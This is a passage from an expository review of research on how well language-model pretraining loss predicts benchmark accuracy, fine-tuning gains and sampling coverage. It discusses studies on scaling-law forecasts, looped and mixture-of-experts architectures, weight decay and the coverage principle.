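The curve is S-shaped. Accuracy stays near b while the loss is high, approaches a + b when the loss is low, and is halfway between them at L₀. The constant k sets the curve's steepness. A common alternative is an exponential, b + a·e^(−cL), which rises faster and faster as the loss falls. The large model's planned compute gives a predicted loss, which gives a predicted accuracy.

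Suppose three small models take a test with four options per question. The numbers are invented.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss (nats per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.30 | 28.3% |
| 10^20 | 3.00 | 37.8% |
| 10^21 | 2.76 | 54.8% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 2.41 | 81% |

The losses fit a curve with E = 1.8. The rest of the loss is 1.5, 1.2 and 0.96, shrinking by a fifth each time compute grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 0.61, so the predicted loss is 2.41. With b fixed at 25%, the score from guessing, the logistic curve through the three accuracies has a = 70%, k = 5 and L₀ = 2.7. At a loss of 2.41, it predicts an accuracy of 81%.

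A small error in the loss has a limited effect on the prediction here. If the large model reached a loss of 2.46 instead of 2.41, the same curve would give 79%. The choice of curve matters far more. An exponential through the same three points gives about 116%, which is impossible. Both curves pass exactly through the small models' three results, so those results can't be used to choose between them.

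Real forecasts use more than three models, but they can go wrong in the same way. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponential curve from loss to accuracy on early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They measured accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the sensible ending for a short passage. The curve explained over 90% of the variation among the early checkpoints but overestimated the final accuracy by 9 percentage points.

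### Many models on one curve

The exponential comes from Gadre, Smyrnis, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three corpora. Average error across a set of benchmarks followed the curve closely enough that they could predict it for larger runs from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute.

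In the same year, Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models with the same loss had about the same scores, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. On some tasks, every model scored at chance until its loss fell below a certain threshold. Researchers had already described "emergent abilities" that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Du and colleagues argued that these abilities depend on reaching a particular loss, regardless of the model's size or how much data it was trained on.

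That finding supports loss as a sign of competence, but it also implies that accuracy is hard to forecast from small models. If all the small models have losses above the threshold, they score about 25% on a four-option test, and their scores don't indicate where accuracy will begin to rise.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2024) found that the average benchmark scores of about 30 public models from many organisations rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed new text, which is loss interpreted as code length. They matched the text to the ability being tested, using source code for programming benchmarks and mathematical papers for mathematics. The study therefore found a good predictor for each area, but did not show that a single loss predicts performance in all of them.

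Qin and colleagues have since tested whether the relationship holds when the training data changes. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from one corpus, Dolma 3. They trained some models on fresh text once, some on the same text many times, and some on text mixed with paraphrases of it that another model had written in formats such as tables and lists of questions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD, followed a single curve when plotted against loss in bits per byte on held-out text, whatever the model's size and training data. This result is informative because training on paraphrases could plausibly have given a model different scores at the same loss.

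Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once the loss is known, knowing how a model was trained adds no information about its scores. That goes beyond the evidence, since all the models shared one architecture and one source of text. Models this small score near chance on harder tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programs), so for those tests they measured bits per byte on the reference answer instead of accuracy. These results also fell on one curve, but showing that one loss predicts another is weaker than showing that loss predicts correct answers.

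Even where a single curve relates loss to accuracy, it may not help rank models with similar losses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained eight models with 150 million parameters on the same 75 million tokens. One was an ordinary baseline, and the other seven trained on altered versions of the task, such as reading text backwards or with some tokens replaced at random. The baseline had the highest loss, 4.000, and the lowest average accuracy on five benchmarks, 41.0%. Among the other seven, the model with the lowest loss, 3.792, scored 42.9%, while the most accurate model scored 43.3% with a loss of 3.870. Across all eight, the rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy is about 0.6.

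Much of the spread in accuracy comes from one benchmark, COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event. The best model scored 60% on it, and the baseline scored 50%. Without COPA, the range of average accuracy shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.2, and one of the altered models falls below the baseline. Several of the remaining scores are barely above guessing. Chen and colleagues treat the accuracies as noisy supporting evidence, and results from eight models this weak can't confirm or refute a ranking by loss.

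### The same models on a different ruler

An average over many benchmarks can follow a smooth curve even when the individual benchmarks don't. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) individually examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On some of the other 28, accuracy got worse as loss improved, or first got worse and then better. The rest showed no trend, too much noise to see one, or a sudden rise that nobody could have extrapolated from the weaker models.

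The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks, tested on models that are small by current standards. Some of the tasks with no trend may have been too hard for every model in the study. But a developer who cares about a particular ability needs the curve for that ability, and on this evidence can't assume that a usable one exists.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure the loss can change which training corpus looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a corpus of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, an open corpus of web pages, source code and other material. For each model they plotted accuracy against loss, measuring the loss once on C4 and once on code in 100 programming languages. They measured accuracy on HellaSwag and on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation.

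| Benchmark | Against loss on C4 | Against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference between the corpora | C4 looks better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models with the same scores, and only the models' positions along the loss axis differ. This is probably because models trained on RedPajama have seen much more code, so they have a lower loss on code than C4 models that answer English questions equally well. When accuracy is plotted against code loss, the C4 models reach the same accuracy at a higher loss, which makes C4 look like the better corpus. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all their text from one corpus, but a developer choosing between corpora can't do that.

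Keeping the validation text fixed doesn't remove every disagreement. Lourie and colleagues took ten tasks that two research groups had both used and measured the loss of both groups' models on C4. They show three tasks on which the results differed:

- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models from Gadre and colleagues rose and fell as loss improved, while those from the other group, Magnusson and colleagues, followed a clean curve. The setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options.
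- On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the models from Magnusson and colleagues showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues trace this to the narrow range of losses those models covered.
- On MMLU, accuracy improved with loss in both setups, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.

The BoolQ case shows a weakness of the experiment more than of loss as a predictor, since testing a wider range of models revealed the trend. CommonsenseQA is more troubling, because developers often treat two versions of a benchmark as the same test. Lourie and colleagues used checkpoints and scores from two existing projects, which may share biases they didn't notice, and they say only that forecasts are unreliable "under current practice". Better ways of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable.

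### From a probability to a right answer

Accuracy would be harder to predict than loss even with perfect data, because of how evaluators convert a model's probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda et al., 2024) traces the steps of this conversion, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

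On many such benchmarks, a question counts as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. An invented question shows what can happen as a model improves:

| | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Correct option's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 29% | Wrong |
| Large model, version 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 34% | Wrong |
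| Large model, version 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 43% | Right |

Both versions of the large model give the correct option five times as much probability as the small model does, so their loss on that option is lower by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. But only one of them gets the question right, because the score also depends on how much probability each version gives the most likely wrong option.

As a model improves, it often gives more probability to wrong options as well as the right one. A model that has learned that the answer to a question is a city will give more probability to every city on the list. To predict accuracy, researchers therefore need to know how the probabilities of the specific wrong options will change, and the loss on the correct answer doesn't contain that information. Accuracy also ignores the size of the lead, so a correct option that wins by 0.10 to 0.09 counts the same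 as one that wins by 0.90 to 0.01.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that compute was most strongly related to the log probability of the correct answer, less strongly to measures that compare that answer with the other options, and least strongly to accuracy. Loss on general text is even further removed from accuracy than that log probability, since it is measured mostly on text unrelated to the question.

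With a cut-off, a tiny change in the model can turn a right answer into a wrong one when two options are nearly tied. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, on nine categories of task in Japanese and English. Scores in most categories improved over the long run, but they fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints in every category except translation. Many individual questions flipped between right and wrong until late in training.

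Larger models' scores were not consistently steadier. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, its score on multiple-choice questions had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A forecast of one checkpoint's score on those tasks would often be off by that much even if the curve used to make it were exactly right. Nishida and colleagues reduced the fluctuations by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints.

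A benchmark's total score can still rise smoothly if its questions cross the cut-off at widely different losses, but it jumps if most cross at about the same loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the trend on a benchmark depends heavily on which questions it contains. This may be why one formula fits some benchmarks well and others badly.

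### Forecasts that replace the average loss

One remedy is to measure loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions instead of on general text. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta did this when forecasting the accuracy of its Llama 3 models. It modelled how loss on the correct option changed with compute, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. This makes the loss relevant to the questions, but it still leaves out the wrong options and the cut-off. The method also suits multiple-choice tests better than tasks such as programming, where a model can be right without reproducing the reference answer.

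Other researchers have made larger changes to the forecasting method. Krajewski and colleagues fit accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss. Patel and colleagues replaced the average loss with statistics about individual tokens in expert-written solutions. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy from token-level probabilities and the language model's earlier scores. All three groups also made a forecast based on loss for comparison.

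| Study | Average error | Average error of the forecast from loss |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1.5 points | 4.4 (straight line), 4.7 (logistic) |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.4 points | 5.9 (exponential) |
| Hu and colleagues | 2.0 points | 3.6 (logistic) |

The rows can't be ranked against one another, because the studies used different models, tasks and distances between the known results and the target.

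#### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their formula is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are different for every benchmark. The formula assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

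In the invented example from earlier, the smallest model's 28.3% is less than 5 points above chance, and Krajewski and colleagues leave out such results because they are too noisy. The other two models have rescaled accuracies (Q) of 0.170 and 0.397, so −ln Q is 1.77 and 0.92. At that rate, −ln Q nearly halves with each tenfold increase in compute and would reach 0.25 at 10^23 FLOPs. That gives a rescaled accuracy of 0.78, or 83% on the test, close to the 81% from the logistic curve.

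Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger error of the two-step forecast to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. They also write that the two-step curves often fit the small models better but still extrapolate worse. The better fit may hold for single benchmarks, such as the ARC Challenge science questions they plot, but in their figures the direct formula fits better on average. It explained 98.6% of the variation among the runs used for fitting, compared with 97.4% for the logistic version of the two-step forecast and 94.3% for the straight-line version.

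An extension of the formula predicts success rates on programming problems when the model gets repeated attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points on results not used in the fit. More attempts raise the success rate without changing the model's loss, so predicting accuracy from loss requires a separate curve for each number of attempts.

The direct formula depends on the training recipe as much as predictions based on loss do. When Krajewski and colleagues trained similar models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. The same amount of compute produced different abilities because the training text was different. They also tested the models only before post-training, which can change the scores.

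#### Reading an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues observe that a model may be unable to solve a problem and still follow the solution. They give the model a solution written by a person or a stronger model and record its predictions at each token. Their measurements include how highly the model ranked the solution's token, whether that token was among its top few choices, and how uncertain the model was. They then average each measurement across the solution with different weightings, such as giving rare tokens more weight. Ten measurements and eight weightings make 80 possible metrics, one of which is the ordinary average loss on the solution.

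The errors in the table come from a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to its checkpoints up to step 80,000 and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times later in training. Their metrics gave the best forecast on five benchmarks, loss on general web text on three, and the number of training steps on two. They describe their forecasts on the other five as comparable to the best one. That is hard to accept for ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, where their error was 4.9 points and the error from loss was 0.1, or for OpenBookQA, where their error was 6.9 points and the error from training steps was almost zero. Their metrics' advantage on average is promising, but with only one model and ten results, it could easily disappear in further tests.

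They also tried to rank 18 finished reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. Their best single metric, chosen using other benchmarks, reached 0.54, and a learned combination of all 80 metrics reached 0.81. The models had been through different kinds of post-training, which makes this a hard test for loss on web text.

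Using more relevant text was not enough by itself. Patel and colleagues tried an existing method called rBridge, which takes a weighted loss on expert reasoning, and it reached only 0.33. The comparison with 0.81 is uneven, though, because they chose and combined their own metrics using some of the models' scores on four of the six benchmarks, then tested the result on the other two. Neither loss was calculated using benchmark scores. Part of the improvement therefore comes from knowing how models did on similar tests.

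#### Learning from earlier scores

Hu and colleagues trained their forecasting network on 144 public training runs, with scores on 66 tasks at many points in each run. To forecast a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text, then predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Keeping the token probabilities separate preserves information that would be lost by averaging them.

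Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves in this comparison an unusual advantage, the true future loss, so any error came from the step between loss and accuracy. The error still averaged 3.6 points, so compounding errors can't fully explain bad two-step forecasts. But the curves were also at a disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task to the pooled training runs and applied it to new runs without using any of the new runs' scores. The error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones, and a developer could avoid some of that extra error by fitting the curve to models of the same family.

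To find out where the improvement came from, Hu and colleagues trained a version of the network that received only the earlier scores. It achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and the token probabilities supplied the other 10%. Another version also received an average of the token probabilities, which is close to what the average loss records. It did no better overall than the version with only scores, and did worse on eight of the ten benchmarks for which they list separate results. Once researchers have tested a model early in its training, its average loss seems to add little to a forecast of its later scores on the same tests. These tests measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and Hu and colleagues caution that results may differ for tasks in which a model writes its own answer.

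## Why models with the same loss can differ in ability

If loss fully measured a model's competence, two models with the same loss would have the same abilities. Researchers can test this by holding the loss fixed, changing something else about the models and seeing whether their abilities change.

Two models with the same loss may make different predictions, each doing better than the other on some tokens, so that their averages match. They may also make the same predictions but compute them differently. Such models are equally able before any further training, but one may gain more from it than the other.

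### Same predictions, different weights

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text because nobody knows the entropy of human text. The artificial text came from a randomly generated grammar, a hidden Markov model (in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines which tokens are likely), and the existing language model OPT, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Since the researchers knew the true probabilities, they could calculate each source's entropy and train models until their loss was close to it. These models predicted a missing token from the text on both sides of it, but the loss has the same form as in next-token prediction.

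The researchers measured ability mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. For text from the grammar, the probe had to identify the grammatical category at a certain place in the sentence's structure.

Liu and colleagues found that models with nearly the same loss differed in accuracy. When training continued after the loss had levelled off, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on a grammar task and 4.0 points on a hidden Markov model task. At nearly equal loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9 points on the grammar task, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model task and 2.0 on OPT's text. They also trained a model with an extra objective intended to damage its later performance without changing its loss, and tested a lookup table containing the true probabilities. The table below gives results on two grammar tasks.

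| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores. This is probably because a classifier can use the intermediate results from which a trained model computes its probabilities, and some of these results describe the structure of the sentence. The table contains only the final probabilities.

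Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Every training step uses a random batch of text, so the weights keep moving even after the loss has stopped falling. The researchers prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, this movement takes the weights towards flatter regions. In their experiments, flatter models had higher accuracy, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish that flatness caused the higher accuracy.

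These experiments are better evidence of what a model could learn than of what it can already do. Two models that had learned the true probabilities would be equally likely to write any given text, so they would succeed equally often at any task drawn from that source. Real language models are also much further from the lowest possible loss than these small models were.

### Differences that fine-tuning reveals

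A similar effect appears on real text. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied only the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each version on six collections of worked solutions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

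| Weight decay | Held-out loss | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | 2 |

The accuracy before fine-tuning comes from five multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and the ranking after fine-tuning comes from the worked-solution tasks. Base models with lower loss scored higher on the benchmarks, but the model with the lowest loss did worst after fine-tuning. A developer who kept only that model would have discarded the two that did better after fine-tuning.

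Han and colleagues call a model's capacity to improve with further training its plasticity. They found that linear probes usually classified the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately when applied to models trained with stronger weight decay. This suggests that fine-tuning may have needed to change these models less, because the information was already in a convenient form. Stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting. The researchers note that these explanations rest on correlations, although a controlled comparison showed the effect of weight decay on fine-tuned accuracy.

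Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, and every group of models included some pairs in which the model with lower loss also did better after fine-tuning. For a 4-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the same setting gave the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned accuracy, though the researchers tried only three settings. They didn't test larger models or reinforcement learning. They expect that a much lower loss may outweigh plasticity in very large models with long training runs.

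### More computation or more parameters

Architecture can change which abilities a model gains as its loss falls. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped Transformer reuses the same layers several times, so it does more computation without more parameters.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues compared the two designs in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2024) after training on 250 billion tokens. Their 24-layer model had about 1 billion parameters. A 12-layer model that ran its layers twice did as much computation with half as many layers of weights. Closed-book questions test knowledge, while open-book questions supply a passage containing the answer. The last column shows the average score on variable-tracking tests, in which the model must follow assignments such as a=1, c=a to find the value of c.

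| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Math problems | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 24 layers, with similar blocks | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The looped model is 5 points better at math than the 24-layer model, even though its loss is 0.065 nats higher. The looped model is worse on both kinds of question answering. The last row is closer to the ideal test because the loss hardly changes. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model without looping but added a penalty that made successive blocks of four layers similar to each other. This model's perplexity was almost the same as the ordinary model's, and its math score was 7 points higher.

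The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The 36.4 is the best result from five versions of the penalty, and the other four scored between 31.0 and 32.8, still above the ordinary model. The looped model's 34.3 is also unusually high, since the other looped designs in the main comparison scored between 24.8 and 29.8 on math. One of those designs, which kept separate weights for the first and last layers, had a perplexity of 7.81, lower than that of the 12-layer model that ran twice, but scored 6 points lower on math. The results on variable tracking are more consistent, because every looped design beat the 24-layer model.

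Looping may help less on other tasks. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) compared a more elaborate looped model with ordinary models of 12 and 24 layers, training on a tenth as much text. Their ten language tests included no mathematics.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 9.49 | 45.27% |
| 12 layers | 9.98 | 44.93% |
| LoopFormer, 3 layers run 8 times | 10.28 | 44.81% |
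| Basic looped model, 3 layers run 8 times | 10.91 | 42.88% |

If we extend a straight line through the two ordinary models, LoopFormer falls almost exactly on it and the basic looped model falls below it. Two points are a weak basis for a line, but these results give no sign that looping improves accuracy on such tests at a given loss.

### When a lower loss comes with worse mathematics

Mixture-of-experts models do the opposite, adding parameters without adding much computation. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore add parameters by adding experts, without increasing the number of experts that process each token.

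Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on a fixed set of 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of it mathematics. Adding experts while keeping everything else the same lowered both training loss and held-out loss. Accuracy rose steadily on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then declined as the loss continued to fall.

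Ordinary overfitting can't explain the decline, since the held-out loss was still falling. But the loss on the correct answers to the GSM8K problems rose again. Measuring loss on relevant text, one of the remedies from the previous section, would therefore have revealed the problem, which wasn't visible in the average over general text.

Models that sent each token to more experts did better at mathematics even when their training loss was the same. In a separate experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested models trained mostly on Python code. Among those that used many parameters for each token, having too many unused experts lowered the loss but reduced the share of programs that worked.

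Both teams explain their results by the difference between memorization and reasoning. Extra parameters help a model recall facts, such as a person's birthplace, because they give it more room to store them. Extra layers or loops help it solve problems with several steps, which require a series of computations that each use the result of the last. Ordinary text is full of names, dates and set phrases that a model can predict from memory, so extra storage can lower the loss without making the model any better at problems with several steps. This violates premise 3 of the original argument for loss, because the improvement is on tokens other than the ones that matter for mathematics.

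An artificial test by Saunshi and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing down any steps. With 32 numbers, a model with one layer never got the sum right, but a model that ran one layer 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, almost matching a model with 12 separate layers. The task needed repeated computation but very few parameters.

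Another explanation, from Nakamura and colleagues, is that dividing a fixed amount of text among more experts leaves each expert with fewer examples from which to learn a general method. In their experiments, accuracy in mathematics peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. They expect that with more text, the best model might have more experts. If so, the decline reflects a shortage of data for that many experts, not a fixed limit of the architecture.

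Memorization and reasoning are hard to separate, though. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a memorization task, yet they also describe it as a test of commonsense reasoning. Picking a sensible ending to a story seems to need some of both. The explanation would be stronger if researchers had classified the tasks by an independent measure before they saw which ones improved.

### A few large failures or many small ones

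Even on only one kind of task, models with equal loss can have different patterns of success. Suppose every prompt has one right response. Model C gives it a probability of 0.1 on every prompt. Model D gives it 0.9 on 80% of prompts and 0.0000152 on the rest. Here the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole right response, averaged over prompts. For Model D this is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 11.094, or 2.30 nats, the same as for Model C. The table assumes independent samples and a perfect checker of responses.

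| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per response | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Solved with 1 sample | 10% | 72% |
| Solved with 16 samples | 81% | 80% |
| Solved with 32 samples | 97% | 80% |

Which model is better depends on the number of attempts. Model D is far better with one attempt, but after a few attempts it has solved nearly every prompt that it's likely to solve. On each of the others, it would need about 46,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Model C is usually wrong on a single attempt, but it can solve every prompt with repeated attempts.

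Coverage describes this difference. A model has good coverage if it gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. In Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, the formal measure compares the probability p that the source of the training text gives a response with the probability q that the model gives it:

$$\text{miss rate at }N = P\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\geq N\right]$$

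Here x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the source. The paper calls this quantity the coverage profile, but "miss rate" is an easier name, since lower is better. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less probable than the source does. If the source always gives the right response, Model C makes every response 10 times less probable than the source does, so its miss rate is zero at N = 32 and 100% at N = 5. Model D's miss rate is 20% at both values of N.

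Divergence, the part of the loss that a perfect model would eliminate, is the average of ln(p/q). The miss rate is how often ln(p/q) reaches ln N. A model with a small divergence can't have many large misses. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that if D is the divergence over a whole response, the miss rate is at most D/(ln N − 1) for any N above e.

For long responses, this guarantee is practically useless. A divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee a miss rate of 10% or less, ln N would have to be 101, which makes N about 7 × 10^43. Yet repeated sampling often works with far fewer attempts, so there must be a better explanation for why models trained to predict text have good coverage.

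### Why coverage can improve faster than loss

The paper's main theorem gives such a reason. It makes three assumptions:

- Some model in the class available to the training procedure matches the source exactly.
- The training examples are independent.
- Training finds the model in that class that gives the examples the highest probability.

With high probability, the trained model's miss rate at any N of 8 or more is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms. Both terms shrink as the number of training examples grows, and both are larger when the class contains more distinguishable models. In the first term, even slightly different models count as distinct, but the term is divided by ln N, which makes it smaller. In the second, models count as distinct only if their probabilities for some response differ by a large factor, which increases with N.

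Neither term includes the length of the response directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues analyse a simple class of models in which the divergence can grow in proportion to the response's length, while the bound on the miss rate depends on length only through its logarithm. They describe this as coverage generalizing faster than cross-entropy. For the same number of examples, the theorem can guarantee good coverage even if the loss on new text is still high.

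A model can have a high loss but a low miss rate because a very bad miss counts no more towards the miss rate than a moderate one. Suppose a source produces 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and a model learns from 500 examples. There is about a 61% chance that the examples contain no 1s. If so, the model that fits them best gives 1 a probability of zero, and its expected loss on new data is infinite. But it fails only when the source produces a 1, so its miss rate is 0.1%.

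If a model assigns many of the training responses probabilities at least N times too low, each one adds at least ln N nats to its loss compared with the true source. Such a model is unlikely to be the best fit to the training examples. This added loss grows with N, which is why the first term in the bound falls as N increases.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. Divergence kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. Training on longer problems raised the final divergence roughly in proportion to their length but didn't raise the miss rate.

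The theorem applies to idealised data and training. The researchers prove that the miss rate can depend on length again under plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic method that updates the weights after each example or batch. Rescaling the updates can remove that dependence. Coverage is also hard to use in place of loss, because calculating it exactly requires the true probabilities of the text. Good coverage of the training text helps with a task only if that text contains good responses to it.

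### What pretraining loss leaves out of a finished model

Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Model D would almost never answer its difficult prompts correctly, so it would have almost no successes on them to learn from. Model C would regularly get some right answers on every prompt, so it could end up the better reasoner even though it starts out solving far fewer prompts in one attempt.

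Post-training can change a model's success rate without lowering its loss on general text. Its examples and rewards favour good answers, which are only a small part of what people write. In the earlier example, accuracy improved over repeated training passes on written-out reasoning, while held-out loss rose.

Tools and extra computation during use can change a model's success rate without changing its weights. A model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication can get the right answer by using a calculator. Its loss on a fixed text stays the same, because it still gives every token in that text the same probability. The loss also stays the same if a developer lets the model reason for longer, take more samples or check its work. An agent's success also depends on whether its software reports errors and allows another attempt, which the base model's loss doesn't measure.

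Nakamura and colleagues measured two of these effects on GSM8K. In one test, each model wrote 128 answers to every problem, and the researchers counted the most common one as its final answer. In the other, they trained the models on GSM8K's training problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Both methods raised accuracy overall. Because the pretraining losses had been measured beforehand, the same loss went with different success rates depending on what the researchers did afterwards.

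Post-training and extra samples raised the scores, but neither eliminated the effect of having too many experts. As pretraining loss fell, accuracy still rose and then declined. The evidence comes from one benchmark and fairly small models, and the reinforcement learning used problems from that benchmark. Broader post-training might change the ranking.

Taking the most common answer is also weaker than using the perfect checker in the example of Models C and D. If Model C gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and a particular wrong answer 0.2, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to outnumber the right one. Good coverage helps only if the system can identify a good response.

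Finished models from different developers differ in architecture, training text, post-training and how they are used. These differences help explain why loss on web text was a weak guide to the abilities of the reasoning models in the previous section.

### Within one recipe and across recipes

Loss closely tracked accuracy in earlier experiments, which is compatible with these failures. When developers scale up a single recipe (one architecture, one source of training text and one set of training choices), a model's knowledge and reasoning usually improve together. Loss can then be used to rank the models well, even though it doesn't measure each ability separately. A different recipe can change the balance between those abilities, so models with the same loss may have different strengths.

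Saunshi and colleagues observed this by plotting accuracy against the logarithm of perplexity during training. They fitted separate lines to a 12-layer model that ran its layers once and one that ran them twice. The two lines nearly coincided on closed-book questions. On math problems, the looped model's line was higher, so it solved more problems at the same loss. Each line could help forecast results for its own architecture, but using one line for both would give wrong forecasts for math.

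The single curve that Qin and colleagues found fits this pattern, since their models shared an architecture and a source of text. Even then, loss seems to predict average scores better than scores on individual tasks, since only 39% of the tasks in Lourie and colleagues' analysis were predictable.

It isn't obvious how much a recipe can change before it counts as a new one. Han and colleagues changed only weight decay, and Nakamura and colleagues needed only to add experts. If recipes that differ in such settings count as the same, then loss doesn't always rank models well within one recipe. If every setting must stay fixed, the rule is more likely to hold but covers fewer of the choices developers make.

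A larger gap in loss is stronger evidence of a difference in ability, but no single threshold works for every task. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary 4-layer model had a loss 0.31 nats higher than a 24-layer model's and scored 9.7 on math, compared with 29.3 for the larger model. A model that applied the same 4 layers six times in sequence had a loss 0.17 nats higher than the 24-layer model's, but was 9 points better at variable tracking. A developer who wants to use loss to compare two training recipes therefore has to test models from both on the tasks that matter, and fit a separate curve relating loss to score for each recipe.

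## Whether low loss gives a model accurate confidence

A developer could skip some of this testing if a model's own confidence were accurate. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its success rate, so a developer could collect the model's confidence on every task and take the average, without marking any answers. Low loss seems to offer this, because cross-entropy is a score for probabilities. The argument has four premises:

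1. Minimizing cross-entropy calibrates a model's next-token probabilities.
2. This calibration carries over to the meaning of whole answers.
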